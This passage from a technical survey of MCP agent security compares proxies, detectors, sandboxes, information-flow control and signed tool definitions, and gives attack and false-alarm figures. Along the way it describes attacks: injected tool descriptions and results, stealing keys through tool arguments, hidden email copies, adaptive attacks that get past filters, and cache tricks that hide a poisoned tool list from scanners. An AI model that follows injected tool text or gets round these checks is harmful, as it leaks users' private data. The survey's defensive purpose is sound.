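A proxy can also look for secrets in every message, whatever the tool. Docker's *MCP Gateway*, an open-source proxy, by default scans messages in both directions for content that Docker describes as looking like secrets. There is some evidence that such checks keep working under repeated attack. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defense configurations with more than 20,000 attacks from an adaptive attacker. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary program code, which checked the model's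 answers before delivery, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. But the test used a few secrets planted in advance, and a customer's address is much harder to recognize as private than a login key.

Rule-based checks take almost no time. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a gateway that first rejects calls with unknown tool names, missing fields or the wrong types of data. It then checks whether the agent has enough privilege for the tool, filters the text of the arguments, and applies a policy of 12 rules. Together, the checks that don't use a language model took an average of 11.3 microseconds in a test with 64 harmless calls.

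When a check fails, each of the proxy's three options has a drawback. In the bug tracker example, blocking the result protects the model from the one hostile report but also withholds the eleven honest ones. Redaction keeps the honest reports, but the detector must find exactly where the hostile text begins and ends. Asking the user gives the decision to someone who knows the task but may have stopped reading such questions. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) calls this consent fatigue and warns that it can seriously weaken human approval as a safeguard.

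A proxy can also reduce the risk without detecting anything. The one in *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) reads an agent's role from a signed token and filters the tool list down to the tools that role permits. A support agent would never receive the description of a payment tool, whether or not it was poisoned.

How a gateway presents the permitted tools also affects how often attacks succeed. *GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared seven gateways, with as many as 1,500 irrelevant tools added to the agent's environment. Four gateways gave the model the full list of tools, and three let it search for tools as needed. Attacks through injected tools succeeded substantially less often with the search-based gateways, presumably because a description that the model never loads can't influence it. GPT-5.1 completed fewer ordinary tasks with the search-based gateways, but GPT-5.4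 did not.

### A proxy that quarantines results

Trail of Bits' proxy, mcp-context-protector, takes the place of the server it protects in the host's configuration. When the user adds a new server, the proxy blocks all the server's features and withholds its tool descriptions from the host. The user reviews the server's general instructions, tool descriptions and parameter descriptions in a separate command-line program. If the user approves them, the proxy stores the approved configuration and opens the connection.

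Later changes go through the same review. The proxy blocks any new or altered tool until the user approves it, and it blocks the entire server if the server's general instructions change.

For tool results, the user can connect a detector of their choice, such as Meta's LlamaFirewall. If the detector flags a result, the proxy quarantines it and sends the host an error message explaining why. The user can read the quarantined text in the command-line program and release it if the alarm was false, so the agent can fetch the original and continue. Because the user reviews the text outside the conversation, hostile text can't influence the model while the user decides.

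Trail of Bits gives no detection or false-alarm rates, and the quarantine works only as well as its detector. The company expects alert fatigue where servers change often, and recommends that security engineers review such changes centrally instead of leaving them to each user.

### MCP-Guard's three stages

Xing, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *MCP-Guard*, published detection rates and delays for a proxy that applies three detectors in order of cost.

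The first stage checks each message for patterns such as database commands, names of sensitive files and references to unknown servers. It rejects any message that matches and passes the rest to the next stage, where a missed attack may still be caught. Xing and colleagues therefore tuned the patterns to avoid false alarms, even though this meant that the first stage missed most attacks.

The second stage is a classifier that estimates the probability that a text is malicious. It uses E5, a model that turns text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Training on examples of MCP attacks raised the classifier's accuracy from 65.4% to 96.0%.

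In the third stage, a language model labels the text safe, unsafe or uncertain. If the label is uncertain, the proxy falls back on the classifier's probability and rejects the text when that exceeds a threshold, for example 0.45.

Xing and colleagues tested the system on a fifth of their data, which they had kept out of training. Their percentages correspond to 432 attacks and 621 harmless items, and the table converts the percentages into counts.

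| Detector | Attacks missed (of 432) | False alarms (of 621) | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns | 264 | 4 | 2 ms |
| Classifier | 28 | 14 | 55 ms |
| Patterns and classifier | 26 | 17 | 49 ms |
| All three stages, with GPT-4o-mini | 2 | 40 | 506 ms |
| mcp-scan, with GPT-4o-mini | 62 | 1 | 613 ms |

Half a second is tolerable for most tool calls, since the agent's own model typically takes at least that long to respond. The third stage is supposed to minimize false alarms, but it more than doubled them, from 17 to 40. It did catch 24 of the 26 attacks that had passed the first two stages. The number of false alarms also depends on the third-stage model. With Llama 2 13B, the system raised 259, more than two-fifths of the harmless items.

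The test's main weakness is that all the harmless items were tool descriptions. The table therefore measures how well a proxy scans descriptions, not how often the same detectors would block a harmless email or web page. That rate could well be higher, because tool results are more varied than descriptions and some legitimately contain instructions, such as the safety advice in a weather warning.

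The attacks also came from the same collection as the training examples, and many were generated by GPT-4. Results can be very different on another collection. Mcp-scan detected 86% of these attacks, but only 4 of the 120 malicious servers that Zhao and colleagues built. Most of those 120 servers had their harmful part outside the tool descriptions.

Even the measured false-alarm rates would burden a busy agent. If they held for the support agent that reads 200 tickets a day, the first two stages would stop about five legitimate tickets daily, and all three stages about 13. If one ticket in 10,000 is an attack, an employee would have to review roughly 640 false alarms from the full system for each real attack.

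### What two filters catch together

Advocates of layered defenses often reason that one filter will catch what another misses. Whether it does depends on how the misses overlap. If two filters each miss 20% of attacks and their misses are independent, the share that passes both is

0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4%.

If both filters miss the same attacks, the second one adds nothing and 20% still pass. The general rule is

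P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

So if the second filter misses half of the attacks that passed the first, 10% get through.

MCP-Guard's results show that two filters can be far from independent. The patterns missed 61.1% of the attacks and the classifier missed 6.5%. If those misses had been independent, both filters would have missed 4.0% of the attacks, or about 17, but they missed 26. The patterns caught 39% of the attacks, but all but two of those were obvious enough for the classifier to catch as well.

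The patterns raised 4 false alarms and the classifier 14, with only one in common, so together they raised 17. Using the patterns alongside the classifier added two detections and three false alarms. The patterns were useful mainly for speed, because they rejected some attacks before the slower classifier had to run.

The language model in the third stage complemented the others much better. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that detectors that rely on different signals are harder to evade than one stronger detector, because the attacker has to get past all of them at once. The third stage detected 24 of 26 attacks, which fits this argument, though the sample is small.

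An attacker who can keep trying will eventually get past either arrangement. If 20% of independent attempts pass the filters, an attacker has a 95% chance of getting at least one through in 14 attempts. If 4% pass, reaching the same chance takes 74 attempts. An attacker who can file support tickets for free can easily make that many, though the attack works only if the model follows the text that gets through. The extra attempts help a defender who watches the alarms, since dozens of blocked tickets from one source are a good reason to block it.

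### Detectors against attackers who adapt

The calculation assumes that the attacker learns nothing from failure. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defenses against attackers who adapted to them and bypassed most of them more than 90% of the time, although the majority had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. So a low rate on a fixed set of attacks, such as MCP-Guard's, is weak evidence of how a detector will perform against attackers who adapt to it.

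*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with ten defenses and a much weaker attacker, who could observe only whether an attempt had succeeded. Several of the defenses were filters that, like a proxy, check tool results before the agent reads them. The table gives attack success rates against three of these filters with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini.

| Filter | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
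|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |

Without any defense, the adaptive attack succeeded 52.4% of the time, so all three filters still prevented a good share of the harm. Adapting the attack also helped less on some other models. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the adaptive attack succeeded against PIGuard only 4.6% of the time. GPT-4o-mini is an old and easily misled model, so the table probably overstates the danger to a current agent.

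Two of the filters, PIGuard and ProtectAI, also cut the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed by a quarter to a half on every model, because they removed harmless text that the agents needed. An organization that saw this in daily use might well switch the filter off.

Defenses that restrict actions did better than those that judge text. One of them, Progent, limits the agent to tool calls that fit the user's request. It kept the adaptive attack's success rate to 7.7% on GPT-4o-mini and lowered the task completion rate by at most 7 percentage points. This suggests that a proxy's argument checks are more effective than its classifier. However, an ordinary MCP proxy never receives the user's request, so it can enforce only rules that somebody wrote beforehand, such as a list of permitted email recipients.

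Action checks are also not yet proven. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a protocol for testing them against a strong attacker who knows the policy. It treats the outcome as an open question and warns that the field may be repeating its earlier mistake.

### What a proxy cannot detect

A proxy reads only the messages between client and server, so it misses attacks that happen elsewhere. In the `postmark-mcp` case, the extra recipient appeared only in the server's own request to the email service, which a proxy would not see. Any local server can also read files or contact other machines directly, and only limits on the program itself, such as a sandbox, would stop it.

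The operator of a remote server can misuse data that the proxy rightly let through. If a company uses an outside service to look up customers, its proxy has to allow customer names in the arguments. The proxy can record the names it sent, but not what the operator does with them. *Research Briefing*, from the cloud-security company Wiz, notes that remote servers may store or process login data and customer information, with the usual risks of leaks and mishandling.

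Built-in tools can also bypass the proxy. If a host reads files or runs commands without using MCP, the proxy has no messages to check. In Kosman's attack, a proxy in front of the weather server alone would not detect the agent reading the key, whichever tool the agent used.

Other attacks do pass through the proxy but look like ordinary content. When a server returns the share price of the wrong company, as in one of the *TrustShiftProbe* attacks, the reply contains no instruction for a classifier to find. Hostile instructions can be just as hard to recognize when the user has asked the agent to follow instructions. Ma and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to do everything on a to-do list. A hostile entry on that list has the same form as a legitimate one. For such requests, the adaptive attack succeeded against PIGuard in 54.2% of cases, compared with 17.3% when the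 user had specified the action and all its details.

A better classifier can't fully solve this, because the entries differ in who wrote them and what the user wanted. Trail of Bits acknowledges that its proxy lacks the conversation history and so can't determine whether a call fits the user's intentions. The host is better placed to do this. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026), a survey of where MCP defenses belong, notes that the host has access to the tool schemas, the intended action and the system's state together.

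### The proxy's own access to secrets

A proxy that inspects every message can read any customer records and passwords those messages contain. Some gateways have even more access. Docker says its gateway manages credentials and handles authentication for all the servers in a user's profiles. An attacker who takes over such a gateway could get into all of those servers, rather than only what a single compromised server can reach.

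If the gateway did not store credentials, they would sit in each application's configuration files, which people sometimes publish by mistake, as the GitHub tokens that Li and Gao found suggest. A single store leaves users with fewer copies to lose and makes a stolen credential easier to replace. It also makes the gateway a more attractive target, so the gateway needs at least as careful a review as any server behind it.

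Logs raise a similar problem. Docker's gateway logs tool calls by default, which would help a company find out after an attack what an agent had done. If the entries include the arguments and results, the log is another copy of the private data, and the company has to decide who may read it and how long to keep it.

A detector that runs on another company's machines also gives that company access to every result it checks. Running the model on the organization's own hardware avoids this, and in the MCP-Guard test it reduced accuracy only slightly. With Llama 3 8B running locally, the full system missed five attacks instead of two, raised 36 false alarms instead of 40, and took 91 milliseconds instead of 506.

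Giving the proxy the user's conversation would let it judge whether a call fits the request, but a compromised proxy could then leak the conversation too. An MCP server can get the conversation only by persuading the model to disclose it, which is a known attack. Trail of Bits decided against giving the proxy the conversation, on the principle that one security control should not work by breaking another.

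## The case for isolation and limited authority

Like a scanner, a proxy that judges messages can stop only the attacks it recognizes. Isolation limits what a server or agent can reach, whether or not anyone has noticed an attack. If a weather server can't open the folder that holds the user's login keys, it doesn't matter how well its developer has hidden the code that looks for them.

Isolation has a considerable advantage against an attacker who keeps trying, because a folder that the server can't open stays closed however many attempts it makes. A sandbox also puts the same limits on every server, so it doesn't have to distinguish a hostile server from an honest one that answers every test identically.

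In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) base their argument on operating systems, which have to keep their protections in place even when somebody has tricked a user into running a malicious program. The paper treats the language model as that user, completely untrusted, and argues that the software around it should control access to files, credentials and the network.

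### Limits on a local server

A local server normally runs with all the rights of the user who started the host. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) replaces this arrangement with permissions like those of phone apps. Each server comes with a manifest, a short file that lists the kinds of access it needs, such as reading files or making outgoing connections. The user then approves particular folders and addresses. AgentBound runs the server in a container, a closed-off environment with its own view of the disk and the network, and blocks all other access. The server's code doesn't have to change.

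The tutorial's weather server needs only a connection to the National Weather Service. If its developer turned hostile, each limit would block something different.

| Limit | Setting for the weather server | What it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Files | None of the user's folders | Reading login keys or documents |
| Network | Only the National Weather Service | Sending stolen data to the developer, or fetching forecasts from a false source |
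| Environment variables (settings that a program inherits, often including access tokens) | None | Reading tokens for other services |
| Credentials | None | Acting through the user's accounts |

A server that does need an account should get a credential that grants only the access its job requires. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, recommends giving each tool its own short-lived token that specifies what the tool may do. In the GitHub demonstration, a token for only the public repository would have kept the agent from accessing the private ones.

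To test the container, Bühler and colleagues wrote a server that steals a private login key. Without limits, the server read the key and sent it out. When they blocked its network access, it could still read the key but not send it. When they restricted its file access, it couldn't read the key. The file limit matters even with the network blocked, because a server that has read the key could put it in a tool result, and the agent might then pass it on through another tool.

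They also ran 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. By their case-by-case account, the container stopped the attacks from eight servers and some of those from a ninth. One of the eight was a weather server that secretly switched to a different forecast address, which the network limit blocked. One attack it didn't stop came from a clock server whose tool description contained an instruction to redirect cryptocurrency transfers. A different server would have made those transfers, using its legitimate access. Fourteen chosen examples can't give a general success rate, but they show that the container limits what a server can reach and doesn't stop it from influencing the agent.

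The protection adds little delay. On a Mac, the weather server took 0.64 seconds to start instead of 0.55, and ordinary operations such as reading a file took less than a millisecond longer on average.

### How much access servers have beyond their needs

Limits are most useful where servers have access they don't need. Bühler and colleagues used a language model to analyze the code of 296 popular servers and list the access each one required. In their analysis, 83.1% needed outgoing connections, 74.1% needed to read files and 49.3% needed to write them. About half the servers therefore didn't need to write files, but any of them could when started in the usual way.

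The same figures also show the limits of a simple yes-or-no permission. At least 57% of the servers needed both to read files and to make connections, the combination an attacker needs to steal data. For these servers, protection depends on how narrowly the user limits the folders and addresses they can access.

The model's lists seem fairly reliable, although the headline accuracy of 80.9% is based on few answers. Bühler and colleagues sent lists to the developers of 96 servers, of whom 17 accepted them and four rejected them. The others did not reply or were still discussing the list. Lists that two of the researchers wrote by hand for 48 servers provide a better test. The model's decisions matched theirs in 787 of 816 cases, and 23 of the 29 errors were omissions, which make a server fail at some task but do not give it extra access.

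*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) describes a toolkit that searches code and descriptions for signs of risky abilities, such as writing files or running commands. It found at least one in 367 of 491 test cases based on 45 real servers. Despite the paper's title, the toolkit doesn't compare these abilities with what the server is for, so it counts a text editor that writes files the same as a calculator that does.

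The toolkit can also run servers in a sandbox and watch their behavior. It flagged all nine servers in a deliberately vulnerable collection, but gave five of them the same risk score, including one whose flaw was outdated software packages. The monitor may have reacted to something these servers had in common instead of to their flaws. The test included no harmless servers for comparison, which could have shown whether this happened.

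### Attacks that stay within the limits

Kosman's second demonstration would succeed even if the weather server ran in a perfect container, because the stolen key goes to the one address the server is allowed to contact.

A network allowlist would also have let through the hidden copies that `postmark-mcp` sent, because they went through the email service the server has to contact. Only a restriction on recipients, enforced outside the server, could have stopped them.

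Checking each call separately doesn't solve this problem. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) tested rules that verify the caller, the operation and the resource it would affect. Such rules can't detect sensitive content passed as an ordinary argument to an authorized destination. For example, a support agent with permission to email customers can send one customer another's records without breaking any of the rules.

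The user can't put a remote server in a container, because it runs on the operator's machines. The user still controls the credential and the data that the agent sends. But another caller can end up using the access that the credential grants. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,137 MCP servers and found that 2,846 of them (46.4%) either didn't check authorization or reused an earlier approval without checking who was calling. A narrow credential doesn't prevent this, but it limits what the other caller can do.

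A sandbox can also fail to cover the MCP servers that need it. Of the four open-source agents that Pirch and colleagues examined, IronClaw sandboxes tools it calls directly but not tools it reaches through an MCP server. NemoClaw sandboxes the whole agent, which covers both cases. All four still mix trusted and untrusted text in one context, so sandboxing the agent doesn't stop a tool result from influencing its next action.

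### Separating the plan from the data

Information-flow control deals with that influence. The software labels each piece of data by its origin and applies rules that forbid untrusted data from determining the agent's actions and private data from going to anyone who isn't entitled to it.

The best-known design is CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. It has two language models, one privileged and one quarantined, and an interpreter that runs the privileged model's plan (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026). Suppose an employee asks the customer-support agent to summarize ticket 512 and email the summary to Dana in billing, and the request includes Dana's address.

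1. The privileged model reads the request and the tool descriptions, but not the ticket. It writes a short program that fetches the ticket, has it summarized and emails the summary to Dana.
2. The interpreter fetches the ticket and stores its text with a label that marks it as untrusted. The privileged model never sees this text.
3. The quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the ticket and writes the summary. The summary inherits the ticket's label.
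4. The interpreter checks the recipient and the summary against the policy for `send_email`. The address came from the employee and Dana is entitled to read the ticket, so the email goes out.

If the ticket contains an instruction to send customer records to a stranger, the quarantined model may well try to follow it, but that model can only return text. The program doesn't look up any customers, and the recipient is already fixed, so no records are sent. The attacker can still corrupt the summary that Dana reads.

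Peters-Gill and colleagues call the guarantee control-flow integrity. Every tool call must follow a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data can still select between branches of that plan. If the program emails billing tickets to Dana and all others to Lee, a ticket's author can influence which of them receives it, but can't add a third recipient. The guarantee doesn't depend on either model recognizing an injection, so rewording the ticket won't defeat it.

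The policies in step 4 are needed because an attacker can supply the data that a legitimate plan uses. If the employee asks for a reply to whatever address the ticket gives, the attacker supplies the address. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with its policies on and off. With them off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on the model MiMo-v2.5. With them on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

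Labels can't determine what an agent should do when a user asks it to follow the instructions in a document. The user has, in effect, given the document's author the right to direct the agent. In two of the reruns without policies, the agent wrote a program that carried out whatever the file requested. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that four independent systems leave much the same cases unresolved, and regards these cases as a general limit of information-flow control.

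Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, list further limits. CaMeL trusts the user's request, so an employee who pastes a stranger's text into a request gives that text full authority. CaMeL also doesn't block side channels, which reveal a secret indirectly. For example, if the number of requests a program sends to a website depends on a secret number, the website's owner can learn the secret by counting the requests.

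The guarantee can also fail when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. One agent put a summary of the database into its message to a second agent, which treated the whole message as its user's request and emailed the applicants' data to an outside address, even though every agent was running CaMeL. The solution was to send instructions and data between agents through separate channels. In a test with 949 attacks on each of five models, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0% with the separate channels.

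### The cost in lost tasks

CaMeL's privileged model has to plan without seeing any results, so it can't change its approach when a file contains something unexpected. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to an unprotected agent's, but later measurements are less favorable.

Most of them use AgentDojo, a set of 97 office, messaging, banking and travel tasks with matching attacks. Tallam and Miller put CaMeL's completion rate at 67%. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, tested an adapted version of CaMeL. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks (30%) when no attack was present, compared with 59 for the competing system. The gap between the two CaMeL results shows how much completion rates depend on the model and the setup, and the developers of a competing system have little reason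 to tune CaMeL carefully.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with five models, including newer ones, on 112 professional tasks that required several agents. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. These runs used no policies, so the completion rate could fall further for a company that enabled them.

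In the attack test, none of the 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 without CaMeL. Adding CaMeL reduced the number of tasks the model completed, with no measurable security benefit in this test. But those attacks did not adapt to the defense, and Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large trial in which adaptive attackers had some success against every leading model tested.

Whether the guarantee is worth its price depends on how persistent the attackers are. If the support agent fails on 13.4% of its 200 tickets a day, employees have to finish

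200 × 365 × 0.134 ≈ 9,800

additional tickets a year. At the lower leak rate in the earlier example, this prevents about one leak every 14 years. If a determined attacker files hundreds of tickets, it may prevent one this month. The loss rate comes from a different kind of work, so the 9,800 is only a rough guide, but few companies would pay that much to protect against rare and careless attacks.

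### Limiting where each value may go

A less restrictive design lets the model see results and decide its next step, but tracks where the data may go. In *ChainCaps* (2026), by Jiang, Yang and colleagues, a proxy gives every value a budget, the set of destinations it may still reach. When a tool t combines the values x₁ to xₖ into a new value y, the proxy calculates

B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ).

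B is a value's budget, and Pass(t) is the widest budget that the tool's manifest allows for its output. The intersection (∩) keeps only the destinations that all the sets share, so combining data can remove destinations but never add any. For example, a summary of a confidential salary table and public news may be sent only to destinations allowed for the salary table.

This rule would stop Kosman's attack if the proxy handled both tools. A login key's budget might include only the user's screen. If the agent put the key in the date field, the proxy would block the call because the weather service isn't in the key's budget, even if nobody recognized the error message as false.

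The proxy can't detect which parts of the model's context went into an argument, so it treats all of them as used. Once the agent has read the key, the proxy would block even an ordinary date in the same session, unless someone authorized an exception. ChainCaps wrongly blocked 45% of a set of difficult harmless tasks, or 20% when it cleared the restrictions between tasks.

In their main test, Jiang and colleagues gave five models 56 attack tasks and 26 harmless ones. Attacks succeeded in 25% to 68% of runs without ChainCaps, depending on the model, and in at most 4.8% with it. The models still completed 96% to 100% of the harmless tasks. The remaining leaks occurred mainly where the proxy couldn't track the data, for example in a script that the agent saved to run later. Jiang and colleagues don't claim that ChainCaps protects against malicious servers, and they assume the manifests are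 correct.

### The usability objection

Critics of strict limits argue that people will not keep them. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes how habitual approvals gradually give an agent far more access than its user intended. AgentBound needs a new approval whenever a server has to work in a different folder, and if the user approves every request, isolation no longer restricts the agent.

This objection is weak when the container holds a server with a fixed job. The weather server gets access to one address when the user installs it and needs no further permission. The objection is much stronger for a general assistant, whose next task might require any file or contact.

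Tallam and Miller suggest asking for confirmation less often. Under their proposal, reading open data needs only a basic check, changing the user's own files needs a quick confirmation if untrusted data is involved, and actions such as sending an external email or making a payment get the full check. A model that reads open data can still pick up an injection, so the later checks have to stop any harmful action that results.

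More precise labels can also recover some of the lost work. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) presents PACT, which applies rules separately to each argument of a call. A rule might then allow untrusted text in the body of an email but not in the recipient field. On three models, PACT matched CaMeL's perfect security score on AgentDojo and completed 8 to 16 percentage points more tasks. It still completed only 38% to 46% of all tasks, which is too low for most everyday use.

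### Why the limits depend on metadata

Someone has to decide which folders a server may open and where its data may go, and that requires knowing what its tools do. When Jiang and colleagues varied the quality of the manifests, the same proxy gave very different results.

| Quality of the manifests | Attacks blocked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Written by experts | 100% | 100% |
| Written with a checklist | 90.9% | 100% |
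| Naive | 27.3% | 50% |

A tool's description is a necessary starting point for a manifest, but it doesn't contain the organization's rules. In *Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability*, Karunanithi (2026) asked 15 models to set limits for 19 tools that read sensitive data. The models allowed too much in 182 of 285 decisions when they saw only the descriptions, and in 99 when they also saw the organization's rule for each tool. The three most advanced models made 27 of these errors in 57 decisions before the rules were added and none after.

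One error can be enough to let data out, however good the other manifests are. As with trial calls, the probability that at least one of M independent decisions leaves an opening is 1 − (1 − p)^M, where p is the probability that a decision is wrong. With p = 8%, it is 22% for three sensitive sources and 99% for 60. Karunanithi found that real errors cluster, because a model that makes errors on one tool tends to make them on others. He estimates that this lowers the figure for 60 sources to about 35%. Before any data leaks, an attacker still has to find an opening and get the agent to use it.

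CaMeL depends on metadata even more directly. The privileged model writes the program before it can see any results, so it has to know their format in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add this information to every tool description in their tests, and MCP makes the output schema optional. CaMeL also trusts tool descriptions. A poisoned description would therefore go straight to the model that writes the program, and the labels on tool results would not help. Scanning and pinning the descriptions protect against this attack, which CaMeL's own guarantee does not cover.

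A false declaration helps a dishonest developer less in some systems than in others. If the developer leaves file access out of an AgentBound manifest, the container blocks access to the files, and if the developer asks for too much, the user can see the request. But a ChainCaps manifest that marks private data as public creates a security gap that the proxy will accept as policy. Someone other than the developer has to check such a manifest against the tool's description and, where possible, its code, because the developer's own annotations are no more trustworthy than the manifest.

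## The case for changing the protocol

The defenses described so far all work around two gaps in MCP. The client has no proof that the tool a server offers is the one the user approved, and the message carrying a tool's output has no reliable mark that separates data from instructions. Shen and colleagues list the first gap as a separate threat, because MCP has no built-in way to check whether anyone has changed a tool's definition, program or behavior since approval.

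Each product therefore has its own workaround. Trail of Bits' proxy stores its own copy of the approved definitions, Snyk's scanner infers from descriptions which tools read strangers' text, and ChainCaps requires someone to write a manifest for every tool. None of this work carries over to other products. An honest developer who wants to sign a definition, or mark a bug report as a stranger's text, has no standard field for doing so, and a host developer can't rely on finding one. The strongest argument for changing the protocol is that only a protocol change would let all developers use the same fields.

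An encrypted web connection doesn't fill the first gap. It shows that the client has reached the right address and that nobody altered the text on the way, but the operator can send different text from the same address tomorrow.

Maloyan and Namiot ran attacks against tools connected over MCP and against the same tools called directly, to measure how much MCP's design contributes to the attacks' success. Attacks through tool responses succeeded in 52.1% of tests over MCP and 28.4% of tests without it. This difference is hard to interpret because the tools, the injected text and the prompting were the same in both conditions, and the paper doesn't explain what the model saw differently. The missing fields are a stronger argument for changing the protocol than these figures.

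### What the July 2026 revision does for scanning

Before the protocol revision of 28 July 2026, a server could tie its tool list to a connection. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of a database server that adds the tool `query` to its list only after the client has called `connect_database`. A scanner that requested the list without calling any tool would never have received the description of `query`. Under the new rule, a list may change over time but must not vary by connection or as a side effect of another request, so the server has to list both tools from the start.

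For honest servers, this makes a scan more complete. It also makes some alerts more informative. If a scan like Padilla's finds that calling a tool changed the list, the server has broken a rule, whereas the protocol previously allowed such changes. The revision also recommends that servers return their tools in a fixed order, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, so a hash of the whole list need not change because of ordering alone.

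The other change concerns caching, or keeping a copy of a list for later use. *TTL for List Results* (McCaffrey, 2026) now requires every tool list to carry two fields. They are a lifetime, during which the client can treat its copy as fresh, and a scope, which determines who may keep a copy. A gateway may store a "public" list and give it to any user, but only the requesting user's client may keep a "private" one.

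The main purpose is efficiency. Twenty subagents that each use the same ten servers previously had to request 200 lists, and now ten are enough. Shared copies can also improve security. A company's gateway can fetch a public list once, scan it and give exactly that copy to every employee's agent. The server receives only one request, so it can't send one list to the scanner and another to the employees.

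A hostile server can prevent this sharing by marking its list private. The private marking isn't a useful warning sign, because honest servers will often use it by default. The official PHP SDK marks lists private with a lifetime of zero unless the developer chooses otherwise, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Caching*.

Lifetimes can also hide a poisoned list from a scanner. Suppose a server sends a poisoned list for 30 minutes, gives it a lifetime of 24 hours, and then returns to the clean version. A client that fetched the list during that half hour may use it for a day, while a scanner that connects later receives only the clean one. The Model Context Protocol's Python client reuses stored lists this way by default. McCaffrey considers the risk from overlong lifetimes minimal because clients can ignore them, but a client has no obvious reason to ignore them. A scanner on the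 user's machine should therefore check the client's stored copy instead of requesting a new one.

A hostile server can ignore the ban on lists that vary by connection. The revision still helps such a server recognize its victims, because the Model Context Protocol says that clients "SHOULD" identify themselves on each request.

The rule may not even forbid a server from varying its list by client name. Alexander explains that lists may still depend on the user's login, because the credentials come with each request and aren't part of the connection. The client's name now comes with each request too. A server that hasn't adopted the revision can also keep using the previous one, which allows lists to vary by connection.

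### Signed tool definitions

A digital signature could show who wrote a tool definition. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, propose an Enhanced Tool Definition Interface that works as follows:

1. The developer creates a private key for signing and a public key that lets others check the signature. Clients get the public key from a trusted source, such as a key registry.
2. The developer signs the whole definition, including the description, the schemas, a version number and the permissions the tool needs.
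3. The client checks the signature before it shows the tool to the user or the model. If the signature is missing or invalid, it can hide the tool or display a warning.
4. The user approves the tool, and the client stores the version, the permissions and a hash of the definition.
5. If the developer later publishes a new version, the client asks the user to approve it again. It also asks if the text has changed under the same version number.

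Pinning already detects changed definitions, as in step 5. The signature adds evidence of who made the change. An attacker who takes over a server but doesn't get the developer's private key can't alter the definitions. The signature also stops an impostor from passing off a tool as another company's, as long as the client knows which key belongs to that company.

If Postmark had signed its tools and users' clients had required Postmark's key, the impostor behind `postmark-mcp` couldn't have produced a signature those clients would accept. A client that accepted any valid signature would have offered no protection, because he could have signed the package with his own key.

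Bhatt and colleagues say that their design counters tool poisoning, but they use the term for a malicious tool that poses as a legitimate one. A signature doesn't stop a developer from hiding instructions in a description, because the developer can sign that description too.

A signature shows who signed a tool's description, but not whether the tool behaves as described. Bhatt and colleagues try to narrow this gap by including a hash of the tool's API contract, a formal description of the requests and responses that the service behind the tool accepts and returns. A changed contract would then require a new version and a new approval. But a program can change what it does with a request without changing the request's format, as `postmark-mcp` did when it added an extra recipient. The developer also supplies the hash, so a dishonest developer could leave the old hash in place.

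*ProbeID* shows that a tool's behavior can change while its version stays fixed. Over eleven weeks of repeated tests, 7 of 59 real tools stopped matching their recorded responses even though the servers' versions were pinned. Changes in outside data may explain some of these differences, and the result doesn't suggest malice. But a signature on those tools' definitions would have remained valid throughout.

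Frequent updates are another difficulty. If developers modify 32.5% of their tools, as in *MCPEvol-Bench*, a user with ten servers of 13 tools each would eventually get about 42 requests to approve a tool again, even if each modified tool changed only once. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that these requests need careful design, but they report no user tests or attack success rates.

ETDI is a separate Python package, described in *Model Context Protocol Python SDK with ETDI Security*, and is not part of MCP. Developers have to turn its features on. Ordinary MCP clients can use servers with signed tools without any changes, but they don't check the signatures.

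*MCPS* (Sharif, 2026), a newer proposal, signs individual messages as well as tool definitions, and it also leaves the core protocol unchanged. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and reached its second version in August 2026.

### Registries and public logs

A signature doesn't stop a developer from signing two definitions of the same tool and sending them to different clients. To detect that, a client needs a copy of the definition from another source to compare with its own. The public MCP registry can't provide one because its records have no field for tool definitions. To study tool definitions, Kraishan had to recover 69,027 tool declarations from source code in 4,238 repositories.

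*Systematization of Knowledge* recommends making a registry the official record of developers' public keys, their signed definitions and a history of changes. A host would compare the definition it received with the registry's copy and reject any mismatch. This would fix the weakness of pinning, which is that a client has no earlier copy to compare against on its first connection.

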